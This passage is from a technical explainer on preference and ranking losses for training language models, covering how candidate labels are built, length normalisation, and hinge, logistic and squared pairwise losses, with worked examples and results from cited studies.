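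All of these labels require a reference, but a reward model can score a response from the prompt and response alone. An AI judge, which is a general language model instructed to grade responses, can do the same. Yuan and colleagues used ChatGPT as the judge for a model called Wombat, which learned from the responses of four models, including ChatGPT. Wombat scored a total of 616 on 80 test questions, compared with 567 for Alpaca.

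People can also rank the responses directly. OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, gives each response a rank but no score, so it doesn't show how much better one response is than another.

### Turning comparisons into labels

Some reward models compare two responses at a time and return the probability that one is better. A ranking loss for a whole list needs one label per candidate. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, sampled eight responses to each prompt, compared every pair with such a model, and averaged each response's chances of winning:

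ψᵢ = (Pᵢ₁ + Pᵢ₂ + … + Pᵢₖ) / K

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability that response i beats response j, K is the number of responses, and a response has a 0.5 chance against itself. Suppose a reward model compares the four candidates from the earlier example and gives these probabilities that the row beats the column:

| | A | B | C | D | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
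| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

The labels show how far apart the responses are as well as their order, with B and C close together and D far behind. Averaging also gives usable labels when the comparisons are inconsistent. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, no ranking agrees with all three results, but each response still has an average.

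When humans rank the responses, Liu, Qin and colleagues set each probability to 1 or 0. Three ranked responses then get labels of 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17, no matter how much better the best one was.

The labels always add up to K/2, so they show how a response compares with the others in its list but not whether it is good. Eight poor responses would get the same labels as eight excellent ones if the chances of each response beating the others were the same in both lists.

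Eight responses make 28 pairs to compare and sixteen make 120, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the list's length. If the candidates are stored, these comparisons are needed only once, before training. Liu, Qin and colleagues suggest that estimating the labels from only some of the pairs could reduce the work.

### Ties and noisy labels

The simplest way to handle a tie is to leave the pair out of the loss. Yuan and colleagues' loss does this by including a pair only if one response has a strictly higher reward. Some losses for whole lists need a complete order, so they rank one tied candidate above another.

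Near-ties are harder to order because the response labeled better may not be better. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats each preference label as a random draw. If people prefer a response with probability 0.7, the other response will be labeled better 30% of the time, even if nobody makes an error. A judge's scores are also noisy. Suppose each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. Two responses whose true qualities differ by half a point will then be ranked in the wrong order 36% of the time, compared with 8% for two that differ by two points.

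Developers therefore often keep only pairs with clearly different scores, much as Hopkins and May did in 2011. The TeleChat developers require a gap of at least two points. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese language models, describes using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the judge and pairing the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest. For helpfulness, the developers kept a pair only if the top score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2. For safety, the top score had to be above 3 and the gap at least 1. They chose one response at random from those tied for the highest score and took up to two from those tied for the lowest.

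Requiring the top response to meet a minimum score prevents a mediocre response from becoming a model answer just because the others were worse. Labels that measure only relative quality, such as averaged win probabilities, can't be used for this check.

Shen, Gong and colleagues' experiments show how much the choice of poor candidates can matter. Their generator scored 46.86 when the ranker learned to separate the best candidate from the lowest-scoring ones. It scored 44.68 when the poor candidates were chosen at random, and 44.16, no higher than the original BART, when they were the next-best ones. The differences between top candidates were probably too small or too noisy for the ranker to learn anything useful.

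A drawback of picking the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates is that the highest score partly reflects luck, as in a wide beam search. Requiring a minimum gap between candidates' scores reduces random errors but doesn't correct a systematic bias in the scores toward the wrong kind of text.

### How a label's faults enter the model

Training on candidates ordered by quality can remove faults that a model learned from cross-entropy training. In the test set of the CNN/DailyMail news dataset, 331 of the 11,490 reference summaries contain the phrase "click here", which pointed to a link. BART had learned the phrase and produced it in 96 summaries. After ranking training, Liu and colleagues' model never produced it, probably because candidates with the phrase rarely had high ROUGE scores.

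Labels can also introduce faults. To check whether their model had merely learned to exploit ROUGE, Liu and colleagues trained a second version on candidates ordered by BERTScore, which matches words by the similarity of their vector representations, so that synonyms can count:

| Model | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 44.29 | 27.38 |
| Trained on ROUGE order | 47.78 | 32.11 |
| Trained on BERTScore order | 47.53 | 32.59 |

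A model trained on either metric improved on the other by more than 90% as much as a model trained directly on that other metric. Liu and colleagues concluded that the improvement didn't come from exploiting the weaknesses of one metric. This is good evidence against tricks that work only on exact word matches. But both metrics compare a summary with the same reference and not with the article, so a summary could repeat a fault in the reference and still score well on both.

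Lee, Goka and Ko (2025), in *BRIDO*, found such a fault. They measured hallucination, meaning summary content that the article doesn't support. They used QAFactEval, which generates questions about the names in a summary and checks whether the article gives the same answers. Liu and colleagues' ranking-trained models did worse than the original BART and PEGASUS on all four QAFactEval measures, on both datasets. The references did worst. On a second tool, G-Eval, in which GPT-4 rates consistency with the article from 1 to 5, the ranking-trained models scored slightly higher than the originals.

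The references are unreliable because they weren't written as summaries. In CNN/DailyMail they are the highlights published with each article, and in XSum, a set of BBC articles, they are each article's opening sentence. Both can contain facts that the rest of the article leaves out, such as the name of an opinion piece's author. Ranking by similarity to the reference rewards candidates that contain such facts, even though the model can only guess them.

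Lee and colleagues then ordered the candidates by their agreement with one another, using each candidate's average ROUGE score against the rest. They reasoned that candidates will tend to agree on a fact the article supports, while invented details will vary. These are their results on CNN/DailyMail:

| | BART | Ranked by similarity to the reference | Ranked by agreement | References |
|---|---|---|---|---|
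| ROUGE-1 | 44.24 | 47.74 | 45.81 | – |
| QAFactEval (F1) | 80.6 | 65.9 | 75.5 | 48.6 |
| G-Eval consistency | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Ranking by agreement recovered about two-thirds of the loss on QAFactEval but gave up more than half of the gain in ROUGE. It also raised G-Eval consistency, though Lee and colleagues used that score to choose their later settings. In those later runs, consistency was highest (4.62) when the reference counted as much as all 31 other candidates combined, so dropping the reference entirely was not the best setting. One weakness of the method is that candidates from one model can agree on the same mistake.

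The drop in QAFactEval scores probably overstates the harm. Lee and colleagues note that the tool gives higher scores to summaries that copy from the article, and ranking training had made Liu and colleagues' model copy less. The share of two-word phrases in its summaries that don't appear in the article rose from 9% to 24%, compared with 49% in the reference summaries.

Shen, Gong and colleagues' results also weigh against a general loss of accuracy. They trained their generator partly on ROUGE scores, using the same CNN/DailyMail articles, and it improved on two other automatic measures of factual consistency. Human raters compared 100 of its summaries with BART's and found the generator's more consistent with the article in 61 cases and less consistent in 32. Their method differs, however, because a trained ranker supplied much of the reward. Lee and colleagues did no human evaluation,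 so it remains uncertain how much hallucination results from ranking by ROUGE.

Reward models and AI judges can check a response against the input and penalize unsupported claims, but their preferences also have faults. If the responses a judge prefers tend to be longer, the ranking loss can teach the model to write longer responses whether or not the extra length helps. The LLM-jp developers limited this effect by discarding any pair in which one response had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other.

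## Choosing the score the model assigns to a candidate

A preference for length can enter training through the model score as well as through the labels, because a sum of log-probabilities depends on how many tokens it covers. Different scores can rank the same candidates differently, and the choice of score also changes how a given loss updates the model.

### Three common scores

One option is the sequence log-probability used so far, log P(y | x). SLiC (Zhao et al., 2022) ranks candidates by it, and so does the later SLiC-HF.

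A second option divides the sequence log-probability by a power of the candidate's length:

f(y) = log P(y | x) / n^α

Here n is the number of tokens in y, and α is a constant the developer chooses. Setting α to 0 gives the sequence log-probability again, and setting it to 1 gives the average log-probability per token, which Yuan and colleagues use. Liu and colleagues leave α adjustable in BRIO. They normalize by length because this is standard practice when comparing the outputs of a neural generator.

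The third score compares the policy, which is the model in training, with a reference model, a frozen copy from before the ranking stage:

r(y) = β [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities under the policy and the reference model, and β is a positive constant. DPO uses this scaled log-ratio as the score and treats it as a reward. A later section derives this interpretation.

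### Length in the running example

These are the scores of the four candidates from the earlier example, with A the best and D the worst:

| Candidate | Length in tokens | Total (α = 0) | Per token (α = 1) | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | −24.0 | −1.20 | −0.060 |
| B | 10 | −10.0 | −1.00 | −0.100 |
| C | 12 | −15.6 | −1.30 | −0.108 |
| D | 8 | −6.4 | −0.80 | −0.100 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6, with one tie |

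A ranks last on the total because it is so long. It ranks above C when scored per token, and first with an exponent of 2, although the model's probabilities are the same in every column. An exponent above 1 favors long candidates, so it helps here only because the best candidate happens to be the longest.

The choice of score also affects how much training must change the model. Suppose D's probability stays fixed and A's score has to rise to match D's. On the total score, A must rise from −24.0 to −6.4 (−0.32 per token), which means raising its typical token probability (the geometric mean) from 0.30 to 0.73. On the per-token score, A only has to reach −0.80, a typical token probability of 0.45.

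A score that penalizes length can therefore train a model to write longer outputs. If the preferred candidates tend to be longer, a loss on total scores has to raise the probabilities of long texts a great deal to overcome the penalty. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) gives this as the reason for dividing the score by length.

### SimPO

SimPO scores each response in a pair with (β/n) log π(y | x), which needs no reference model. Its pairwise logistic loss requires the preferred response to outscore the other by a margin. Meng and colleagues tested it in four setups, starting from Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B models. Their main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for the judge's bias toward longer answers. SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 percentage points.

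They then removed the division by length:

| Length-controlled win rate | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9% | 19.1% |

Without normalization, the model produced long, repetitive text. The rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for this model, compared with 0.34 for SimPO and 0.59 for DPO. The correlation is only a rough guide to response length, since DPO's responses were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter.

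How much removing length normalization hurts SimPO may depend on the setup. *AlphaDPO* (2024) also tested SimPO without it, and that version beat DPO on the same measure in three of four settings, once by 30.5% to 20.3%. The per-token score also doesn't account for all of SimPO's success. Yuan and colleagues' method uses essentially the same score with a different loss, and its win rate on the base Mistral model was only 11.6% in Meng and colleagues' tests.

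### Whether ranking makes length correction unnecessary

Beam search commonly divides by a power of length when it compares finished outputs, whatever score the model was trained on. Zhao and colleagues tested whether their ranking-trained model still needed this correction. They measured average ROUGE on four summarization datasets relative to the fine-tuned model with the correction:

| | With length normalization | Without |
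|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.00% | −5.15% |
| After ranking training | +3.42% | +3.31% |

Removing the correction reduced the fine-tuned model's performance by 5.15% and the ranking-trained model's by only about 0.1 percentage points. Most of the fine-tuned model's drop came from CNN/DailyMail, where its ROUGE-1 score fell from 44.74 to 39.37, and SAMSum, a set of chat dialogues, where it fell from 53.67 to 50.28. Its score barely changed on the other two datasets.

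A likely explanation is that SLiC trains the total score directly. When a good long candidate scores lower than a bad short one, the loss corrects the order, so the total becomes a better guide to quality across lengths. Zhao and colleagues describe the original problem inconsistently. They write in one place that fine-tuned models underestimate the probability of longer sentences and in another that these models are biased toward longer outputs. The first description fits better with a sum that falls as tokens are added.

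The correction also had the side effect of increasing repetition. On summaries of Reddit posts, it raised the share of outputs with consecutive repeated phrases from 0.26% to 0.90% for the fine-tuned model, and from 0.03% to 0.12% for the model after ranking training.

### What per-token scores leave out

How often a model produces a given text depends on the text's total log-probability, not on the average per token. Suppose training raises A's per-token score to −0.70 and leaves D's at −0.80. A now leads, but the totals are −14.0 and −6.4, so the model is still about 2,000 times as likely to produce D's exact text. (This doesn't mean that it rarely writes long outputs, because there are far more possible texts of twenty tokens than of eight.)

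Meng and colleagues argue that average log-probability approximates the metric that guides generation. This is reasonable for beam search with length normalization, which uses the average to choose among finished outputs, but less convincing for sampling. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is unclear how to sample from length-normalized probabilities.

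Dividing by length also changes the gradient. When A and D form a pair, the loss multiplies the push on each of A's tokens by 1/20 and the push on each of D's by 1/8, so it pushes each of D's tokens down 2.5 times as hard as it pushes each of A's up. If both candidates began with the same words, the upward and downward pushes on those words would no longer cancel, as they do without the division, and the words would become less likely.

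Per-token scores are more stable, though. If every token in a 200-token response becomes 1% less probable, the response loses 87% of its total probability but only 1% of its per-token probability. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) uses per-token probabilities for this reason in a penalty that limits how far training shifts a model's probabilities.

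A small gap in per-token score can correspond to a large change in probability. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a length-normalized log-ratio and β = 0.5. At that β, a margin of 7 corresponded to a per-token log-ratio difference of 14. The typical token in a rejected response had become about 1.2 million times less likely than under the reference model.

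### What log-ratios measure

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every candidate has a log-ratio of zero. D's initial lead of 17.6 over A in total log-probability doesn't affect the scores, and A can outscore D as soon as its probability rises above its starting value. Training therefore doesn't have to raise the total log-probability of long candidates to the level of short ones.

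The drawback is that a candidate can lead on log-ratio and still be the less likely one. Take two responses of ten tokens each, with β = 0.1:

| | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability before training | −14 | −10 |
| Log-probability after training | −12 | −11 |
| Log-ratio | +2 | −1 |
| Scaled log-ratio | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The preferred response now scores 0.3 higher than the rejected one, and the pairwise logistic loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.55. But the rejected response is still e (about 2.7) times as likely as the preferred one. The two are equally long, so length doesn't explain the difference in likelihood.

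Meng and colleagues found that, in almost half of the training pairs that a DPO model ordered correctly by log-ratio, the preferred response had the lower average log-probability. Chen and colleagues consider the order of the probabilities more important in practice, because users get samples from the policy, not from the ratio.

A reference model also adds computation and memory use. Meng and colleagues measured about 20% less running time and 10% less memory per processor for SimPO than for a standard implementation of DPO. Developers can avoid keeping the reference model in memory by computing its log-probabilities once, before the first update, as *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) does.

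### Dividing the log-ratio by length

A log-ratio is also a sum over tokens. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.1, A's log-ratio reaches 2.0 and D's only 0.8. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) attributes DPO's tendency to favor long, lower-quality responses to this growth with length. The usual remedy is to divide each log-ratio by the response's length. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes this version with β = 5, while ordinary DPO commonly uses 0.1. These settings are less different than they look, because 5 times the average equals 0.1 times the sum when a response has 50 tokens. At 500 tokens, it equals 0.01 times the sum.

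Evidence on whether length-normalized DPO works better than ordinary DPO is mixed. *Tulu 3* (2024), which presents a set of openly documented chat models, tried DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO, and only the last improved on the starting model overall. The average score with length-normalized DPO ranged from 46.8 to 57.3 depending on β, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) tested a version of DPO that gives some tokens more weight than others, and found that length normalization significantly lowered its results on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard.

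### Length bias in recent models

Changing the score can't remove a preference for length that is already in the labels. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, found that AI judges tended to prefer longer responses. Pairs that rank a large model's response above a small model's had the same bias, since larger models write more. Models trained on such data wrote much longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favored verbose answers, while state-of-the-art ones can overcorrect and penalize them.

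Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, measured the effect with about 31,000 judgments from 227 human annotators. They compared DPO with three corrections:

- R-DPO adds α times the difference in length to the preferred response's lead. With α = 0.005, a preferred response that is 100 tokens longer gets a head start of 0.5, so the loss pushes it up less.
- SamPO, from *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), computes the log-ratios from equal numbers of sampled tokens.
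- BA-DPO, their own method, learns the size of the head start from the data and applies it when one response has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Suppose the head start is 0.8, close to what one model learned, and the log-ratios are tied. A pair then gets a weight of 0.31 if the longer response won and 0.69 if the shorter one did, compared with 0.5 under DPO.

To see whether a model still relied on length, they checked how often its log-ratios agreed with the annotators on new pairs. The "gap" below is the agreement rate on pairs with very different lengths minus the rate on the other pairs. A positive gap suggests a bias toward long responses, and a negative gap suggests a bias toward short ones.

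| | Qwen2.5 0.5B: average tokens | Gap | Llama 3.1 8B: average tokens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |

DPO lengthened responses by 96 tokens for the smaller model and 68 for the larger one. SamPO did not shorten them. R-DPO removed most of the increase but reversed the bias, and BA-DPO removed about half of the increase and most of the gap. The right length is unknown because longer answers are sometimes better, and Ferrara and colleagues prove that one can't distinguish a shared bias toward length from a real benefit of length from the judgments alone. Their baselines did not include SimPO or length-normalized DPO.

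Suppressing one bias can strengthen another. With R-DPO at its published strength (α = 0.02), the smaller model's answers shrank to 138 tokens, but 70% used Markdown, compared with 62% under DPO. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) likewise found that formatting could still distinguish preferred from rejected responses in some datasets after a length-normalized loss had reduced the effect of length.

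Olmo 3 corrected the data instead. It limited the difference in length between the two responses to 100 tokens in its chat and multi-turn pairs, but not in the rest of the preference data, because it found that longer answers help with reasoning tasks.

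## Losses that compare candidates in pairs

Once every candidate has a model score, a pairwise loss compares the candidates two at a time and adds up one term for each pair. The term depends on the better candidate's lead, which is its score minus the worse candidate's:

d = sᵢ − sⱼ

Here i is the better candidate and j the worse one, so a negative lead means that the model has the pair in the wrong order. A gradient step pushes the better candidate's score up with some weight w and the worse one's down with the same weight. These are the main choices:

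| Loss | Term for one pair | Weight w | Where w is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge without a margin (RRHF) | max(0, −d) | 1 | d ≥ 0 |
| Hinge with a fixed margin (SLiC's "rank" loss) | max(0, m − d) | 1 | d ≥ m |
| Hinge with a margin that grows with rank distance (BRIO) | max(0, λ(j − i) − d) | 1 | d ≥ λ(j − i) |
| Hinge with a margin that grows with the quality gap (SLiC's "margin" loss) | max(0, c(qᵢ − qⱼ) − d) | 1 | d ≥ c(qᵢ − qⱼ) |
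| Logistic | log(1 + e^−d) | σ(−d) | Nowhere, but w shrinks as d grows |
| Squared, with a target gap (IPO) | (d − g)² | 2(g − d) | Only at d = g, and w is negative beyond it |

The constants m, λ, c and g are positive, and qᵢ and qⱼ are the two candidates' quality labels. In BRIO's loss, i and j are also the candidates' ranks, with 1 being the best.

### How large a lead is enough

A hinge loss is zero when the better candidate's score leads the worse one's by at least a set margin, and it rises linearly as the lead falls below that margin. Without a margin, a pair gets no weight once its order is right, however narrowly, and a model that gives every candidate the same score has zero hinge loss. Yuan and colleagues left the margin out of RRHF because the loss worked well without it and they didn't have to tune the margin λ. RRHF also has a cross-entropy term that trains on the best response,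 which can separate candidates that the ranking term leaves tied.

Zhao and colleagues apply their margin to total log-probabilities. In their final models the margin was 10, so a better candidate had to be e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely as a worse one before the pair stopped contributing to the loss. They sample pairs from the candidate set instead of using every pair, which saves memory during training.

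Over all pairs, BRIO's loss and a fixed-margin loss reach zero under the same condition if the fixed margin m equals λ. BRIO requires the first candidate to lead the fourth by 3λ, but this follows whenever each candidate leads the next by at least λ. If each lead is 0.1, for example, the first candidate is 0.3 ahead of the fourth. Before the list is in order, however, BRIO's loss keeps distant pairs active for longer. A margin based on quality gaps does change the final condition, because it requires only a tiny lead between candidates of nearly equal quality.

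When a hinge term reaches zero, only the other terms in the loss continue to train the model. *3D-Properties* (2024) analyzes this for a version of SLiC with a cross-entropy term of strength η on the preferred output. Below the margin, the preferred output has a weight of 1 + η and the rejected one has a weight of −1. Above it, the weights are η and 0, so the loss keeps raising the probability of the preferred output but no longer pushes down that of the rejected one.

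The logistic loss has no cutoff, and how fast its weight fades depends on the scale of the scores. Many methods therefore multiply the lead d by a constant β, giving the term log(1 + e^−βd). *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that DPO's loss, divided by β, approaches a hinge as β grows. That hinge is satisfied once the preferred response leads in log-probability by as much as it did under the reference model. If the reference model favored the rejected response, the required lead is negative, so the hinge can be satisfied while the preferred response is still less likely than the rejected one.

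The squared loss is the only one in the table that can reduce the better candidate's lead over the worse one. When the lead exceeds the target g, the pair's weight is negative, so training lowers the better candidate's score and raises the worse one's until the lead returns to g.

### The losses on four candidates

In the running example, the per-token scores are −1.20 for A, −1.00 for B, −1.30 for C and −0.80 for D, and the quality labels are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. With m, λ and g all at 0.1 and c at 0.5, the six pairs contribute these amounts:

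| Pair | Lead | Hinge, no margin | Hinge, fixed margin | Hinge, rank distance | Hinge, quality gap | Logistic | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| A over C | +0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0 |
| A over D | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| B over C | +0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| B over D | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
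| C over D | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| Total | | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.40 | 4.68 | 0.83 |

(The logistic entries are rounded, so they add up to slightly less than the total.)

The four pairs in the wrong order add to every loss. A leads C by 0.1, which is enough for the fixed margin but not for the other two. B leads C by 0.3, so every hinge loss is zero for that pair. The logistic loss for the pair is still 0.55, and the squared loss is 0.04 because the lead is too large.

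The totals aren't comparable across columns. The weights show what each loss would do to the scores:

| Candidate | Hinge, no margin or fixed margin | Hinge, rank distance or quality gap | Logistic | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (best) | +2 | +3 | +1.62 | +1.6 |
| B | 0 | 0 | +0.43 | −0.4 |
| C | +1 | 0 | −0.28 | +1.6 |
| D (worst) | −3 | −3 | −1.77 | −2.8 |

All the losses raise A and lower D, but they differ in how they move B and C. The logistic loss raises B and lowers C, which widens B's already correct lead over C. The squared loss lowers B and raises C. The simpler hinges raise C because C's only active comparison is with D.

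The logistic weights here are fairly close, between 0.43 and 0.62 per pair, because the leads are small. With β = 10, they range from 0.05β for B over C to 0.99β for C over D. The loss divided by β is then 1.36, close to the hinge loss of 1.3 without a margin.

### The best candidate against the rest

A loss doesn't have to use every pair. Of the 120 pairs among sixteen candidates, only 15 include the best one. Lei and Liang use only pairs of this kind in CORE (Candidate-Output Ranking from Errors), their 2026 objective for planner goals. For each candidate that is worse than the best one, it adds a logistic term with a margin based on the quality gap Δ, and then takes the average:

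average of log(1 + e^(−d + 0.1Δ))

Here d is the best candidate's lead in per-token score. A candidate's quality is the F1 score of its whole goal, which measures overlap with the correct goal's conditions, plus a quarter of its F1 score for relations between objects. Lei and Liang set the smallest Δ to 0.01. The full objective adds cross-entropy on the reference goal with equal weight.

On the running example, with Δ taken from the quality labels, the margins for B, C and D are 0.03, 0.04 and 0.08, and their loss terms are 0.81, 0.66 and 0.96, which average 0.81. The weights are +0.55 for A, −0.19 for B, −0.16 for C and −0.21 for D. The loss pushes B's score down harder than C's, although B is better, because B currently has the higher score. It also doesn't reward B for being better than D, whereas the all-pairs logistic loss raises B's score.

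That is acceptable when one output is correct and the rest are errors, as with most planner goals. It suits translation and summarization less well because, as Shen, Sarkar and Och pointed out in 2004, the second-best candidate is often nearly as good as the best.

CORE's margin has very little effect at the scale of these scores. In Lei and Liang's dishwasher example, the complete goal's quality is 0.161 higher than that of the goal without dish soap, and 0.375 higher than that of the goal without soap or cup. The scores all lie within 0.008 of one another, and the margins are 0.016 and 0.038. Before averaging, the two pairs get weights of 0.503 and 0.507, so more than doubling the quality gap changes the weight by less than 1%. The logistic curve is almost a straight line near zero, so the objective treats all pairs about equally unless something multiplies the scores, as β does in SimPO.

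### Results on summaries and dialogue, 2022 and 2023

Liu and colleagues' BRIO, which uses a hinge loss over all pairs of candidates, improved models that were already strong. It raised BART's ROUGE-1 score from 44.29 to 47.78 on CNN/DailyMail and from 55.78 to 57.75 on *New York Times* articles. On XSum, it raised PEGASUS's score from 47.46 to 49.07. A version trained on only 100 CNN/DailyMail articles reached 45.81, averaged over three runs.

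They also trained a model with the ranking loss alone and used it to choose among BART's candidates. It reached 47.28, compared with 46.67 for SimCLS, an earlier system whose reranker was a different kind of model. So most of the gain could be achieved by choosing better among existing summaries, and the model that learned to rank and write together scored somewhat higher.

Ranking training also made the model less overconfident about individual tokens. Before it, BART gave its tokens an average probability of 74%, but only 37% were correct when compared with the reference summary. Afterward, the average probability was 67% and 43% were correct. Liu and colleagues' loss has no term that targets overconfidence, and the model remained overconfident.

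Zhao and colleagues compared four losses using the same 15 beam-search candidates per input and the same similarity label. They tuned the learning rate and any margin constant separately for each loss. The fourth loss, expected reward, raises the average label of the candidates, weighted by their relative probabilities, instead of comparing candidates in pairs.

| Loss | Gain in combined ROUGE over the fine-tuned model |
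|---|---|
| Hinge with a fixed margin | 4.27% |
| Hinge with a margin based on the quality gap | 3.63% |
| Hinge with a margin based on rank distance (BRIO's loss) | 3.49% |
| Expected reward | 3.47% |

They concluded that the relative order of the candidates matters more than the size of the differences in quality. The evidence for this is weak. The gap between first and second place is about 0.2 points on the combined ROUGE scale, and the table gives no measure of variation between runs. The fixed margin had the highest ROUGE-1 score on three of the four datasets but the lowest on the fourth, Reddit posts, where it scored 30.34 and the others scored 30.84 to 30.99. The comparison with BRIO's loss also changes two things at once, because that loss covers the whole list and the fixed-margin version uses only sampled pairs. The table does clearly show that each of the four losses improves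 a fine-tuned model.

With the fixed-margin loss, a two-billion-parameter PEGASUS model improved by widely varying amounts on all eight tasks that Zhao and colleagues tried. ROUGE-1 rose from 44.31 to 47.97 on CNN/DailyMail but only from 49.57 to 49.77 on XSum. The ranking-trained models also used a beam of ten, compared with five for the fine-tuned ones, though a wider beam doesn't reliably help fine-tuned models.

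Yuan and colleagues compared RRHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for training on human preferences. PPO keeps up to four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that predicts future reward. RRHF needs one or two. Starting from Alpaca, both methods reached an average reward of −1.03. In 100 human comparisons, RRHF's response won 27 times, lost 25 times and tied 48 times. From two weaker starting models, RRHF reached a higher average reward than PPO, with −1.34 against −1.62 for one model and −1.19 against −1.25 for the other.

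This is good evidence that a hinge loss on stored candidates could match the PPO setup it was compared with. It is weaker evidence about PPO in general, because PPO's results depend heavily on its settings, and the settings used here came from a software library's recipe for a different model.

In the ablation mentioned earlier, training without the ranking term raised Alpaca's reward only from −1.18 to −1.14, so the ranking term accounts for roughly three-quarters of the improvement to −1.03. It also made the model's scores agree more often with human preferences. On pairs from the human preference data, Alpaca gave the preferred response the higher per-token score 45% of the time, compared with 46% after PPO and 62% after RRHF. The reward model that supplied RRHF's labels did so 68% of the time.

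### One-sided preferences and the squared loss

The logistic loss keeps falling as the difference between two responses' rewards grows, which becomes a problem when people always prefer the same response. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) analyzed this for DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. DPO's derivation uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one response beats another is the sigmoid of the difference in their rewards. If people always prefer the first response, that probability is 1, which requires an infinite difference. The optimal DPO policy then gives the other response a probability of zero for any value of β, the constant that should keep the policy near the reference model.

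Preferences in real data look one-sided even when they aren't. Suppose 80% of people prefer one response to another. Three raters will all choose it 51% of the time, and their preference will look unanimous. With one rater per pair, every preference looks unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that a separate reward model partly avoids the problem, because developers regularize it and so keep it from reaching the infinite rewards that would fit such data.

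Identity preference optimization (IPO) instead maximizes the probability that the policy's response beats one from the model that produced the training data, minus τ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The probability can't exceed 1, so it can outweigh the KL penalty only by a limited amount.

The best policy for this objective has a simple property. Let h be the log-ratio lead, meaning the log-ratio of policy to reference probability for one response minus that for the other. At the optimum, h equals the difference between the two responses' average chances of winning, divided by τ. Nobody knows those chances, but recorded preferences can stand in for them:

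1. Enter each pair once with the preferred response first. It won, so the target for h is 1/τ.
2. Enter the same pair again in reverse order. The response now in first place lost, so the target is 0.
3. Average the two squared errors:

½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + a constant

The result is a squared loss with the target gap g = 1/(2τ). If a policy starts with two equally likely responses and the first always wins, IPO trains it to give the winner a probability of σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.51 when τ is 10, 0.62 when τ is 1 and 0.99 when τ is 0.1. DPO pushes this probability toward 1 at every setting.

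Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the pattern with three possible responses and one recorded comparison for each pair. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on the response that won both its comparisons, regardless of the regularization strength τ. IPO stayed near the uniform starting point when τ was large. The experiments used toy problems with no language model, and the researchers note that stopping training early can also limit this effect.

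IPO's loss can reach zero on a pair while the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability. Chen and colleagues point out that IPO's target for the policy's log-probability gap is the reference model's gap plus 1/(2τ). In the earlier pair, the preferred response had a log-probability of −14 under the reference model and the rejected one −10, so the reference gap is −4. With τ = 0.5 the target is −4 + 1 = −3, which leaves the rejected response about 20 times as likely as the preferred one. With τ = 0.1 the target is −4 + 5 = +1, and the order is right. For every pair to be ordered correctly, 1/(2τ) has to be large enough for the pair that the reference model gets most badly wrong, and the same amount is then added for all the others.

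### Comparisons since 2024

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, tested whether the shape of the loss matters for language models. They treated the hinge, logistic and squared losses as members of one family, f(βh), and added three more from the literature on classification. Near the start of training, when h is small, every smooth member behaves alike:

f(βh) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βh + ½f″(0)β²h²

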